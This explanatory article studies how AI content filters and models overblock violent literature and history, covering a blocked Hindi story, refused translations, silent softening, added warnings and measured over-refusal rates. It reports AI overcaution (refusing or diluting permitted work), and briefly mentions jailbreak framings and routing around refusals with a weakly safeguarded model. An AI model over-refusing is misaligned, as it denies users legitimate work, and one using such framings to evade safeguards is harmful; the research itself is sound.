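# Overblocking of literary and historical violence by AI content filters

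## What does it mean for an AI filter to overblock?

A filter overblocks when it withholds material that its own purpose gives no good reason to withhold. Critics of web filters in American schools and libraries were using the word "overblocking" by the early 2000s, and it also applies to the filters on AI systems that now discuss, translate, summarise and write text for a very large public. Companies use these filters to stop threats, incitement, sexual abuse and instructions for attacks, but the filters sometimes also block folk tales and war memoirs.

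Adaptiv's *Why Did an AI Flag a Raksha Bandhan Story as Prohibited Content?* (2026) describes a recent case. Adaptiv is a software company that runs Bhaskar Reader, an app for getting young Indians to read literature in Indian languages. In April 2026 it tried to add a passage from "Raksha Bandhan", a Hindi story by Vishwambharnath Sharma "Kaushik" that schoolchildren have read for decades. The story is named after a festival on which sisters tie a thread, called a rakhi, around their brothers' wrists. It is about a girl who has lost her father and brother. Her mother scolds her in her grief, and a young stranger gives the girl money for a rakhi, taking her brother's place. The scolding is the closest the story comes to violence. The AI model behind the app returned an empty response and the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT.

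Adaptiv suspects that two sentences triggered the filter. In one, the mother tells the girl that she "ate" her father as soon as she was born, an ordinary Hindi idiom of blame. In the other, the young man "forcefully" puts the coins in the girl's hand. Both are guesses from reading the text, since the error message did not identify a sentence. Adaptiv does not name the model either. Google's Gemini models use the same code, and Google's *Safety and content filters* says it comes from a filter that developers cannot adjust and that usually concerns child sexual abuse material. If the model was a Gemini, that filter blocked a story about a stranger's kindness.

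Forum reports of overblocking are anecdotes. In *Crazy censoring*, a user of Google AI Studio, a workbench for developers, complains that it marked classic Asian literature "Content not permitted" with every filter switched off, but the post does not name the works. In *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, the user pfc reports a block on "Slm", Turkish shorthand for "hi", but someone who replied ran a test and found everything working. Such posts show that something odd happened to one person on one day. We can't use them to estimate how often filters overblock, because hardly anyone posts about the stories that went through.

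### Flags, thresholds and blocks

Many filters rest on a classifier, a program that gives a text a score or label for a category such as violence. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores at or above it. Acting and not acting can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

| | The filter flags it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
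| **Harmful material** | Correct flag: a real threat to a classmate | False negative: the threat reaches the classmate |
| **Harmless material** | False positive: a Grimm tale gets a flag | Correct pass: the tale reaches the reader |

Lowering the threshold moves texts from the right-hand column to the left-hand column in both rows, so the filter blocks more threats and more fairy tales. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

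A false positive becomes overblocking only when a flag leads to a block. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" setting, under which the filter labels material but blocks nothing. A correct label can also lead to a bad block, which matters more for literature. When the digital rights group EFF (2003) studied blocking software in schools, it counted a web page as overblocked if the software had put it in the wrong category, or if the category was right but the page did not merit blocking. A classifier may correctly label a battle scene "violence", and the mistake is then to assume that the scene should be blocked because it contains violence. In the table, the scene still counts as a false positive because the rows sort material by harm rather than by subject.

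The score can measure either the probability that a text belongs to the category or the severity of its content. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes more severe violence. The filters on that page use only probability, whereas Google's cloud service for businesses takes severity into account by default. Neither score measures whether the text is fiction, so a war novel could score high on both without harming anyone.

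### Where a text can stop

Moderation can stop material at any of four layers. First, developers select the text that a model learns from. *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) notes that Google tries to remove harmful content at this stage. Second, developers train the model to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour that OpenAI trains its models towards, and says that they do not fully match it yet. Third, classifiers outside the model check what the user sends and what the model writes back. Fourth, whoever builds a product sets its rules, which may be stricter for a children's app than for a research tool.

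A model's refusal of a harmless request is usually called over-refusal. It should be distinguished from a classifier's block because different people can fix each problem. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a developer whose harmless request fails today has probably encountered either a fixed protection or the effects of the model's own training, and can't change either through the filter settings. Marlena Wisniak, a human rights lawyer who has studied the use of language models to moderate social media, similarly told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, that a decision by the maker of a base model carries over to the platforms that build on it unless they retrain the model on that specific point.

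### Four things people ask for

People ask AI systems to do four rather different things with violent works, and evidence about one of them tells little about the others.

Discussing a book is the easiest kind of request for a model to handle. The user names the book and asks about its plot, themes or readership, and the model answers from what it already knows. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six chatbots with 17 such questions about each of 400 books. Half the books came from the American Library Association's records of book challenges, which are formal requests that a library or school remove or restrict a title. The chatbots declined in 0.07% of cases, and the paper concludes that for these books there is essentially nothing for a jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals) to unlock. The prompts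 supplied a title and an author but no chapter, so this result applies only to discussing a book. The recorded objections to the challenged books also concerned sex, LGBTQ+ themes, race, politics or religion, not violence.

In a transformation request, the user gives the model a text to translate, transcribe, summarise or analyse. Adaptiv made such a request, and so did Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford, who asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman prisoner of war in Austria during the Great Turkish War. Tekgürler supplied the text one sentence at a time, and Gemini left part of it untranslated, though the task did not require it to invent any violence. Tekgürler draws on an old distinction between using words to convey one's own intent and mentioning them to quote or describe, and argues that translation has much in common with mention, even if it is not plainly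 a case of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly instructs models to translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user has supplied, on the ground that the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. But the model may not fill in missing parts, or use a title or link to fetch material that it could not otherwise give.

That argument does not apply to new violent fiction, which does not exist until the model writes it. A novelist who wants a massacre scene relies on a separate exception. The *Model Spec* tells models not to produce "extreme gore", except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where it is appropriate. Whether a model should write the scene therefore depends largely on what counts as extreme and what counts as art.

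Screening differs from the other cases because the readers who lose access to a book have not used the AI themselves. A school or library asks an AI which of its books are unsuitable and acts on the answer. The model can contribute to overblocking without refusing anything, because a person with authority over the shelves withholds the books. Some of the questions that Yu and colleagues asked are close to this use. In one, a parent asks whether to let a 14-year-old read the book; in another, someone asks for a neutral library catalogue note on why people have challenged it. But a model that gives sensible advice on a single title might still do badly when asked for a list of titles to remove.

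### What the user gets back

In a refusal, the model writes that it will not do the task. In *Why Does Gemini Misinterpret Neutral Texts as Negative?*, Muhammad_Wildan_Habi describes asking an experimental Gemini 2.0 model to translate a Persian aphorism meaning that one can live by rotting or by burning. The model declined because the content was "harsh", but other tools translated the lines without trouble. A refusal is annoying, but the user can see it and can argue, rephrase or go to another tool.

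A blocked call gives the user less information with which to challenge the decision. The program that sent the request gets an error code and no content. On Google's cloud service, a filter that stops a reply empties the field that would have held it and gives the model no feedback. A person at a keyboard will see that something failed, but a program working through a newspaper archive may leave a gap that nobody will know about unless the programmer logged the errors.

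Silent softening is even harder to spot, because the user receives a complete and fluent text. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and slang, without any instruction about tone. The model refused 232 times in 70,041. In a sample rated by language experts who did not know which sentences were the originals, the most offensive sentences had become much milder. In one published example, the model replaced a homophobic form of address with "individual". The experiment shows that a model can soften text even when it almost never refuses, but it tested taboo words, so it does not show that models tone down killings.

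It is harder to tell whether an omission is overblocking. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses the term "soft censorship" for cases where a model leaves out something about a political figure that 80% of models mention, but notes that some of the models with high omission rates simply write shorter answers. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* describes how ChatGPT, summarizing a survivor's testimony, left out the moment when a mother cut her finger to wet her thirsty child's lips with blood. A filter may not have caused this, since any summary leaves out details, sometimes important ones.

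The mildest outcome is a warning that leaves access intact, which is mostly what Yu and colleagues found. The chatbots answered questions about challenged books at about the same length as questions about other books, but more often added a phrase such as "mature content". Such a warning is not overblocking because it withholds nothing, and a parent who asks whether a book suits a 14-year-old presumably wants it.

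Librarians still distrust such phrases. The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems* distinguishes neutral aids to finding a book from "prejudicial" labels, which rest on a value judgement and serve to warn readers, discourage them or block access. The association opposes prejudicial labels. For school librarians, AASL's *Labeling Practices Position Statement* (2021) gives "mature themes" as an example of a warning to avoid, and chatbots use nearly the same phrase. A reader who sees the warning first approaches the book with suspicion, and a teacher who expects complaints may quietly choose another book.

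The worry is greater if the warning is based on a book's reputation rather than its contents. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 65% of their challenged books contain sexual content, while the chatbots mentioned it in 87.5% of answers about those books. Some of that gap may not be overwarning, since a keyword search would also count answers that mention sexual content only to explain that a complaint was unfounded. The biggest rise in warnings also came from the catalogue prompt, which asks why people have challenged the book and so more or less asks for a warning.

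### The same words, doing different things

Filtering is hard because the same words can be a depiction, a threat, praise or an instruction. "I want to shoot someone" is dialogue in a crime novel but a possible emergency in a chat. OpenAI uses that sentence as an example, and prefers that the model urge the user to talk to someone rather than simply refuse. In OpenAI's other examples, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who merely asks but refuse a user who wants to build one, though the arithmetic is the same. It should give a factual account of the Islamic State group but decline to write the group's recruiting pamphlet. It may quote an antisemitic slogan from the 1930s only if it identifies the slogan as propaganda and explains the harm.

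The difference in each pair lies largely in who is speaking and why, rather than in the disputed words. A human editor usually knows this context, but a classifier may have only one passage to judge. It also works inside systems with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will call their request a novel because they have learnt that it helps. Earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues supports this, finding that a model which refuses a direct question will often answer it when it is given a plausible professional framing. A filter that allowed everything with a literary label would therefore fail against anyone willing to lie. Wisniak thinks automated removal by language models is still too risky and expects too many errors in both directions. Wisniak also expects both kinds of error to harm marginalised groups most, since platforms disproportionately silence their posts and they are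 the most frequent targets of abuse.

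## Why do filters mistake stories and histories for threats?

Filters mistake stories for threats mainly because they lack context. An old murder report shows how this can cause errors at each layer of filtering. In the report, a drunken man comes to his mother's door with a razor and wounds his own throat. When she seizes his hand, he shouts "Damn her, I'll kill her" and cuts her throat. A waiter hears her cries, drives him off and holds him until help comes.

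In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found this report in a collection of out-of-copyright texts and ran it through a classifier trained on modern web text, which gave it a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1. The researchers wanted to keep such texts because a literary description of violence need not promote it. A human reader would notice at once that a narrator is describing a past crime and that the people involved must be long dead.

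### Word lists

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The makers of C4, a collection of web pages used to train many language models, removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Such a list ignores context. A list of sexual terms would probably let the murder report through, while a list that included "kill" would remove it along with most crime fiction. Arnett and colleagues often found the word "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or some other animal.

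Companies still use word lists. The Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs use Google's models, has an error code called "blocklist", and Microsoft includes blocklists in the default safety policies for the OpenAI models it hosts.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A trained classifier takes the whole passage into account. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers traditionally write a policy, collect thousands of examples that are safe or unsafe under it, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier never receives the policy, so if the policy bans threats but allows crime reports, it can learn this only from the examples. It may not learn it if the examples include few crime reports.

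Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small current classifier that is simple enough to follow step by step. Its input is a list of labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and 14 categories of harm, followed by the text. For each harm category it computes a number *s*, which is higher the more strongly the text fits the category. It then turns *s* into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

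A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a value of 3 gives about 0.95. If the probability for any harm category reaches 0.5, the user's prompt counts as unsafe, even if the classifier's general label was "safe". Because this rule can only add flags, it catches more harmful prompts but also produces more false positives. A score of 0.51 in one category would be enough to flag the murder report, even if the classifier had labeled it "safe" with high confidence.

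The scores themselves can be wrong because of overfitting, which means that a classifier has learned patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. If "kill" appears mostly in abusive comments, a classifier can do well in training by flagging the word, but it will fail on texts that use the word differently. The classifier that Arnett and colleagues tested seemed too sensitive even to "fear" and "army". One of its false alarms was a newspaper scan that ran together three unrelated items: advice on discipline (men will "fear, hate and strike, or love, respect and obey"), an advertisement for baking powder, and a notice that the census takers would outnumber the standing army.

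Old language seems to trigger filters even where there is no violence. A passage of Deuteronomy scored 0.99, though it mostly tells the Israelites what not to eat, such as a kid boiled in its mother's milk. The researchers suspect that the archaic English was too different from the classifier's training data. A French text about church bells scored 0.97. It includes an inscription from 1753 recording that a clergyman gave a bell in thanks for winning a lawsuit.

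The bell text was mostly in capitals and full of garbled accents. These errors are typical when software converts a scanned page into text. In a newspaper story from the same project, "me" became "rae" and "husband" became "hushand". People can read past such errors, but they make toxicity classifiers less accurate, according to earlier research cited by Arnett and colleagues.

These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often, because the researchers picked them from the texts with the highest scores. The explanations are partly guesses. The classifier measured toxicity in general, so its scores are weak evidence about the filters on today's chatbots.

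### Filtering the books that models learn from

A bad score can also keep a book out of a model's training data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that anyone may legally use to train a model. It includes many old books and newspapers, which the team values for their style because most training data comes from the web and models often write blandly. But many of these texts contain racism and other prejudices that a model could learn to repeat, so the team wanted a filter. A filter made for web pages might have removed much of this limited supply.

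Arnett and colleagues built a classifier called Celadon for the purpose. People first scored a handful of passages to set a standard. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 then scored two million, and the team trained Celadon, which is much faster, on part of the result. Celadon gives each text a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of prejudice. A text that mentions violence objectively should get 0, and a call for violence should get 3.

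Violence was the hardest category to control. All the language models the team tried as scorers reacted more to violence than to anything else, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, often gave a 3 where people did not. Celadon matched Llama's violence score about 80% of the time, but this figure measures agreement with another model rather than with a historian.

The rules for acting on the scores are lenient, partly to make up for this. They work on the sum of the five scores:

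- A text with a total of up to 3 stays as it is, unless it has a 3 in a single category.
- A text with a total of 4 to 6, or with a 3 in one category and nothing else, stays in the collection with a content warning.
- A text with a total of 7 or more goes to a language model for closer scrutiny and possible rewriting.

Violence alone can contribute only 3 points, so the murder report could get a warning but would never reach the rewriting stage. A colonial war memoir might reach it, because 3 points for violence, 3 for racism and 1 for religious prejudice would bring its total to 7. The language model would then have instructions to remove every trace of toxicity while keeping the style. A model trained on the expurgated memoir would learn it as if it were the original. There is some protection, because the language model should return a text unchanged if it finds nothing toxic in it.

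Even before this, Langlais and colleagues use another model to correct scanning errors in old texts, and it may in effect rewrite badly damaged pages.

### How models learn to refuse too much

If the murder report gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse to summarise or translate it. Developers train models to refuse by showing them harmful requests paired with refusals, and the models can then also refuse harmless requests that look similar.

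Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a mathematical account of this. Suppose that a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful prompt *x*. The chance that it will refuse some other prompt *x′* then changes roughly in proportion to a quantity *K*, which measures how similarly training treats the two prompts:

change in the chance of refusing *x′* ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

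The researchers estimated *K* while training small open models. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful, and it hardly fell during training. The models therefore learned to refuse both together. One example pairs a question about "terminating people I don't like" with a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. When the researchers added an earlier training stage that taught the models to separate the two kinds, over-refusal fell and the models remained about as safe.

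Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to the stock apology that begins most refusals. They trained the same small models on refusals with and without the apology. A model trained on apologies followed by explanations would not say how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on the explanations alone gave instructions. On one test, dropping the apology raised the share of harmless but alarming questions that one Llama model answered from 39% to 71%. On one of two sets of harmful questions, the share it answered also rose, from 2% to 6%. The apology probably causes overblocking because it is the same for requests about bombs, poison and fraud, so the easiest cue for a model to learn is the wording these requests share with harmless ones, whereas an explanation must include what is wrong with the request.

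Both studies used short questions and small models, so their results may be a poor guide to how a leading chatbot handles a page of a novel. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models differently, teaching them the text of its safety policies and how to reason about applying them. This should make the models less dependent on alarming words. The next section covers measurements of how often current models still refuse harmless requests.

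### Microsoft's severity scale

The companies that host models put further filters around them. Microsoft's filter grades violent text by severity and, by default, blocks any user prompt or model reply graded medium or high.

| Level | Violent text that Microsoft puts there | By default |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Words related to violence in generic contexts such as education, history, media and science | Passes |
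| **Low** | Violent or graphic scenes in fiction that do not glorify violence; personal experiences of violence; mentions of death at low intensity | Passes |
| **Medium** | Graphic depictions at medium intensity; threats; instructions for violence; references to genocide, the Holocaust and known mass shootings, even without endorsement | Blocked |
| **High** | Terrorist propaganda; plans for attacks; references to forced labour | Blocked |

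Most literature should pass under this scale. A war novel that does not glorify war belongs under "low", which passes, however graphic the novel is. The murder report is harder to place. It is history, which suggests "safe", but it also describes a throat cut "almost from ear to ear", which may count as a graphic depiction. Microsoft's definition of medium severity, which is partly depiction at "medium intensity", doesn't settle which level applies.

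Histories of atrocity do worse because, read literally, the definitions mean that Microsoft's default setting blocks a sober reference to the Holocaust. This is inferred from the documentation, not tested, and the classifier may well give an ordinary textbook sentence the "safe" grade that the scale assigns to history. But an administrator who runs into the problem can't solve it just by moving the threshold, because threats and instructions for violence have the same grade as references to the Holocaust, and a setting that allows one allows them all. Even that setting might block a memoir of slavery, because references to forced labour are graded "high". The scale for images similarly grades pictures of genocide in historical or educational settings as "medium".

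Microsoft calls the "low" threshold the least restrictive, but also says that it flags everything graded low or above, which makes it the most restrictive setting short of blocking everything. A teacher who chose it to loosen the filter would instead make it start blocking fiction.

Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages. Those would include the Hindi of "Raksha Bandhan" and the Ottoman Turkish of Osman Agha's memoirs, though nothing suggests that Microsoft's filter was involved in either case.

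### Google's probability filters

The adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API, which act on probability alone, have no category for violence. The nearest is "dangerous content", which covers text that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities. The others are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and attempts to get round the filters. The murder report fits none of these categories.

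At Microsoft's default setting, even a perfectly accurate classifier would block references to the Holocaust, because the definitions put them in a blocked grade. If one of Google's filters blocked the murder report, the classifier would have misclassified the text. Google's categories suit literature better in principle, since they mostly concern what a text does rather than what it depicts. But a classifier still has to learn that distinction from examples, and it may overfit as easily as any other.

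Google's cloud service for businesses scores both the probability and the severity of harm, and by default it blocks a reply if either score reaches the threshold. In an example from Google's documentation, a program tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and to list disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks the reply as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, even though Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual and these insults are directed at the universe. These filters are off by default for recent Gemini models, so most developers will not have this problem unless they turn them on.

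The developer of an app makes that choice. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains how the app's code sets the categories to watch and the threshold for blocking. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a more flexible system, in which a developer can change both with every request and set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1. In its example, a creative-writing platform turns off the filter for political content, and it could presumably turn off the one for violence too. Such settings can supply context that a classifier lacks. For example, the operator of a newspaper archive knows that its texts are old newspapers.

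Filters can differ in what they label "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public tests and filter models follow inconsistent policies. The filter it describes therefore has a third label, "controversial", which developers can treat as safe or unsafe. A graphic battle scene might reasonably get that label, and a children's app could then block it while a university library allows it.

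### Classifiers that read a written policy

A newer kind of classifier takes the developer's written policy as input, along with the text to classify. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. They write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. An archive's policy could allow a report or story that describes a killing unless it praises the killing or urges others to kill. The developer can change this rule by editing a sentence, whereas a traditional classifier would have to be retrained on new examples.

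This should help with the murder report, but only if the rule fits the case and the classifier applies it. The classifier may also need facts that are not in the passage, such as the year the document was created. Common Corpus records that year for each document, and an archive could supply it with the text.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model applying a written policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out potentially problematic texts, which a reasoning model then reviews. This arrangement suits literature if the fast classifier only refers texts for review, because the reasoning model never applies the written policy to a text the classifier has already blocked.

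OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies to each text at once, which a model passed only if it was right about all of them. The larger model passed 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, both slightly better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reasoning model at 43.2%. Because a single mistake counts as a failure, these rates don't show how often the models are wrong about any one policy. Developers should be careful with the models' written reasoning, which can include invented content and even rules that are not in the policy.

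*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that details matter. The researchers gave general-purpose models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social media platform, along with posts they had judged by hand. Models given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. With the full policy, none of the four main models flagged any of 1,000 harmless posts from news media, universities, governments and similar organisations. This is encouraging for factual writing about violence, though a social media post is much shorter than a chapter.

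But a model may fail to apply an exception that is written into its policy. When two of the models had to justify their decisions on one set of posts, each cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. In one common kind of disagreement, one model called a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while the other called it safe and cited an exception. Llama Guard, a model made for safety filtering, did worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy.

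A written policy also does not settle how cautious a model will be. In *AdaGuard* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 applied custom policies on two tests. On one it flagged too readily, catching 93.8% of the unsafe texts, but only 69.3% of its flags were right. On the other it was rather lenient, catching 74.9% of the unsafe texts, and 88.9% of its flags were right.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a good filter's flags can be wrong because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

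| | Requests | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| **Harmless** | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter flags 10,940 requests, and 950 of those flags are right:

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten flags are therefore false positives. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 harmless requests.

Majumdar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe. Of the flags each of the four models raised, 31% to 55% were correct, compared with about 72% for the example filter above if it were run on the same posts. The four models caught only 58% to 67% of the unsafe posts, and their results imply that they wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% to 3.6% of the safe ones. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts in the sample, but it caught only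 12% of the unsafe ones.

The filter in the example passes 99% of harmless requests, even though few of its flags are correct. But the 1% it wrongly flags may be concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless requests involve violent literature and the filter flags half of them. Those 500 errors would be a small part of the 9,990 false positives, so the overall error rate could still be 1% while a historian or crime novelist found the system nearly unusable.

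### A book in 300 pieces

Many systems also judge long works in fragments, which can separate a passage from its context. If the murder report were cut in the wrong place, one fragment might contain little more than "Damn her, I'll kill her", without the narration that shows it is a quotation. A longer work also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose that a program splits a harmless book into 300 fragments and that each has a 0.5% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole book gets through is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 22%. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore:

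1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

With an error rate of 0.05% per fragment, the chance of a false flag somewhere in the book falls to about 14%. An error rate that seems tiny for a chat message can therefore be far too high for a book, especially if a single flag stops the job.

Real errors are not independent. If an old spelling or a violent theme misleads the classifier on one page, it will probably do so again a few pages later. The false flags are therefore concentrated in fewer books, and the share of books with at least one flag is lower than in the simple calculation. For example, if errors always came in runs of five neighbouring fragments, a book would have 60 independent chances of an error instead of 300, and the 78% would fall to about 26%.

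The error rate may also differ between books. Suppose one book in ten is violent, each fragment of a violent book has a 5% chance of a false flag, and the other books never get one. The average is still 0.5% per fragment, but now only 10% of the books get a flag, and they include practically every violent book.

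## How often does it happen?

Measured refusal rates for harmless requests on violent or otherwise sensitive subjects range from 0% to 69%, depending largely on the task and the model. Chatbots almost never refuse to discuss a well-known book, but two small models refused nearly half the time when researchers gave them interviews with shooting survivors. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary requests about violent literature or history fail, so each figure below applies only to the task and models tested.

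### Discussing a book

In February 2026, Yu and colleagues asked six models from 2024 and 2025 their 17 questions about each of 400 books. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals (about one in 1,360), and 27 of those were about challenged books. DeepSeek-V3 refused most often, declining 10 of 3,400 questions about challenged books.

Warnings were far more common. On average, 44.6% of answers about challenged books contained one, compared with 33.3% of answers about other books. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These counts are rather crude, because software looked for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit". When models were asked for a book's "most controversial or explicit scenes", warnings were slightly less common for challenged books than for others, perhaps partly because answers about all kinds of books repeated the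 word "explicit".

The results for violence were the opposite. The models mentioned it in 76% of answers about challenged books and 86% of answers about the others. The researchers conclude that models respond to violence according to its purpose, and so treat the killing in *War and Peace* as historically instructive rather than objectionable.

The figures don't support that conclusion. A model's mention of violence may be a warning, praise for the author's treatment of it or part of a plot summary. The unchallenged books may also simply contain more violence. They include *War and Peace*, *Les Misérables* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, while people challenged the other books mostly over sex, LGBTQ+ themes and race. The researchers estimated how many books in each group contain sexual content but give no such estimate for violence.

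A proper test would keep the violence the same and change its purpose. For example, it could compare a novel that mourns a massacre with one that celebrates it, and count the warnings for each. None of the 17 questions made this kind of comparison.

### Analysing and translating violent texts

Refusals can be much more common when the user supplies the text. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues asked two small Meta models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington area who had survived firearm violence. They could run these models on university servers, which kept the interviews private. They ran 118 experiments, varying the prompts and how they divided the interviews, mostly into pieces about a paragraph long. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, though the rate varied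 widely between experiments.

The refusals most often cited graphic detail in the men's accounts of being attacked. Some cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the prompts said that the work was research on survivors. Slang also caused refusals, and the n-word almost guaranteed one, even though the speakers were not using it as an insult. The models often refused passages about sex and race too, which the original interviews set out to cover. The 44% is therefore not a rate for violence alone. The researchers sorted the models' stated reasons by keyword, and those reasons may not be what caused the refusals.

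The refusals removed as much as 65% of what some of the men had said. Yet experiments with many refusals found about as many of the human analysts' themes as experiments with few, so a researcher who looked only at the final list of themes might not notice how much of the interviews was missing.

Other models would probably have done better, judging by *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models on 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They asked each model to extract the key information from each paragraph twice, once plainly and once with an opening statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs that each model refused.

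| Model | English, plain | English, with role | German, plain | German, with role | French, plain | French, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 69.0 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Llama refused 19% of the plain requests across the three languages, while Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused almost none of them. The high refusal rate for the survivors' interviews may therefore have more to do with Llama than with language models in general.

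The legal role raised Llama's refusals in English from 18.8% to 69.0%. This is surprising, since a lawyer might expect to get more help after explaining the purpose of the work. The effect was similar with 1,000 harmless questions that sounded violent, sexual, illegal or otherwise alarming, and there Gemma refused more often too. In Gemma and Apertus, the legal role caused more refusals than a crude jailbreak in which the model was told that the usual restrictions did not apply.

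The researchers don't know why this happens. They suggest that such questions are already close to what models learn to refuse, and that adding the role is enough to trigger a refusal. Most of Zhu and colleagues' prompts told the model to act as an anthropologist, which may also have increased refusals. But giving the model a role is different from claiming one for the user, and the effect may not hold for larger models or other wordings.

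Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested mostly larger models on harsher material from the same court. They began with over 15,000 documents, used a list of obscene and violent words to find 648 sensitive passages, and kept the 100 most severe. They asked five models to translate or summarise these passages in four languages, and made each request three times. The table gives the percentage of answers that were refusals or included a disclaimer, such as a note that the passage is disturbing.

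| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

Gemma refused almost as rarely as Qwen, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations. A court clerk who asks for a translation doesn't want added commentary on the crime. Of the 100 passages, 89 concerned sexual content or minors and 11 concerned physical violence, so these rates are a weak guide to how the models would handle a war memoir.

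Refusal rates depended heavily on the target language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. The same request could also fail once and succeed the next time, and the researchers attribute about 27% of the variation in outcomes to chance. A single attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model will always or never refuse a text.

The researchers also ran into the problem while translating the passages for their test. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so the researchers used Grok 4.3, which they chose for its weak safeguards. They don't say how often the other models refused.

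*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for leading commercial models. In the summer of 2025, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. These are not refusal rates for violent texts, because most of the topics were not violent and DeepSeek refused many passages on subjects censored in China.

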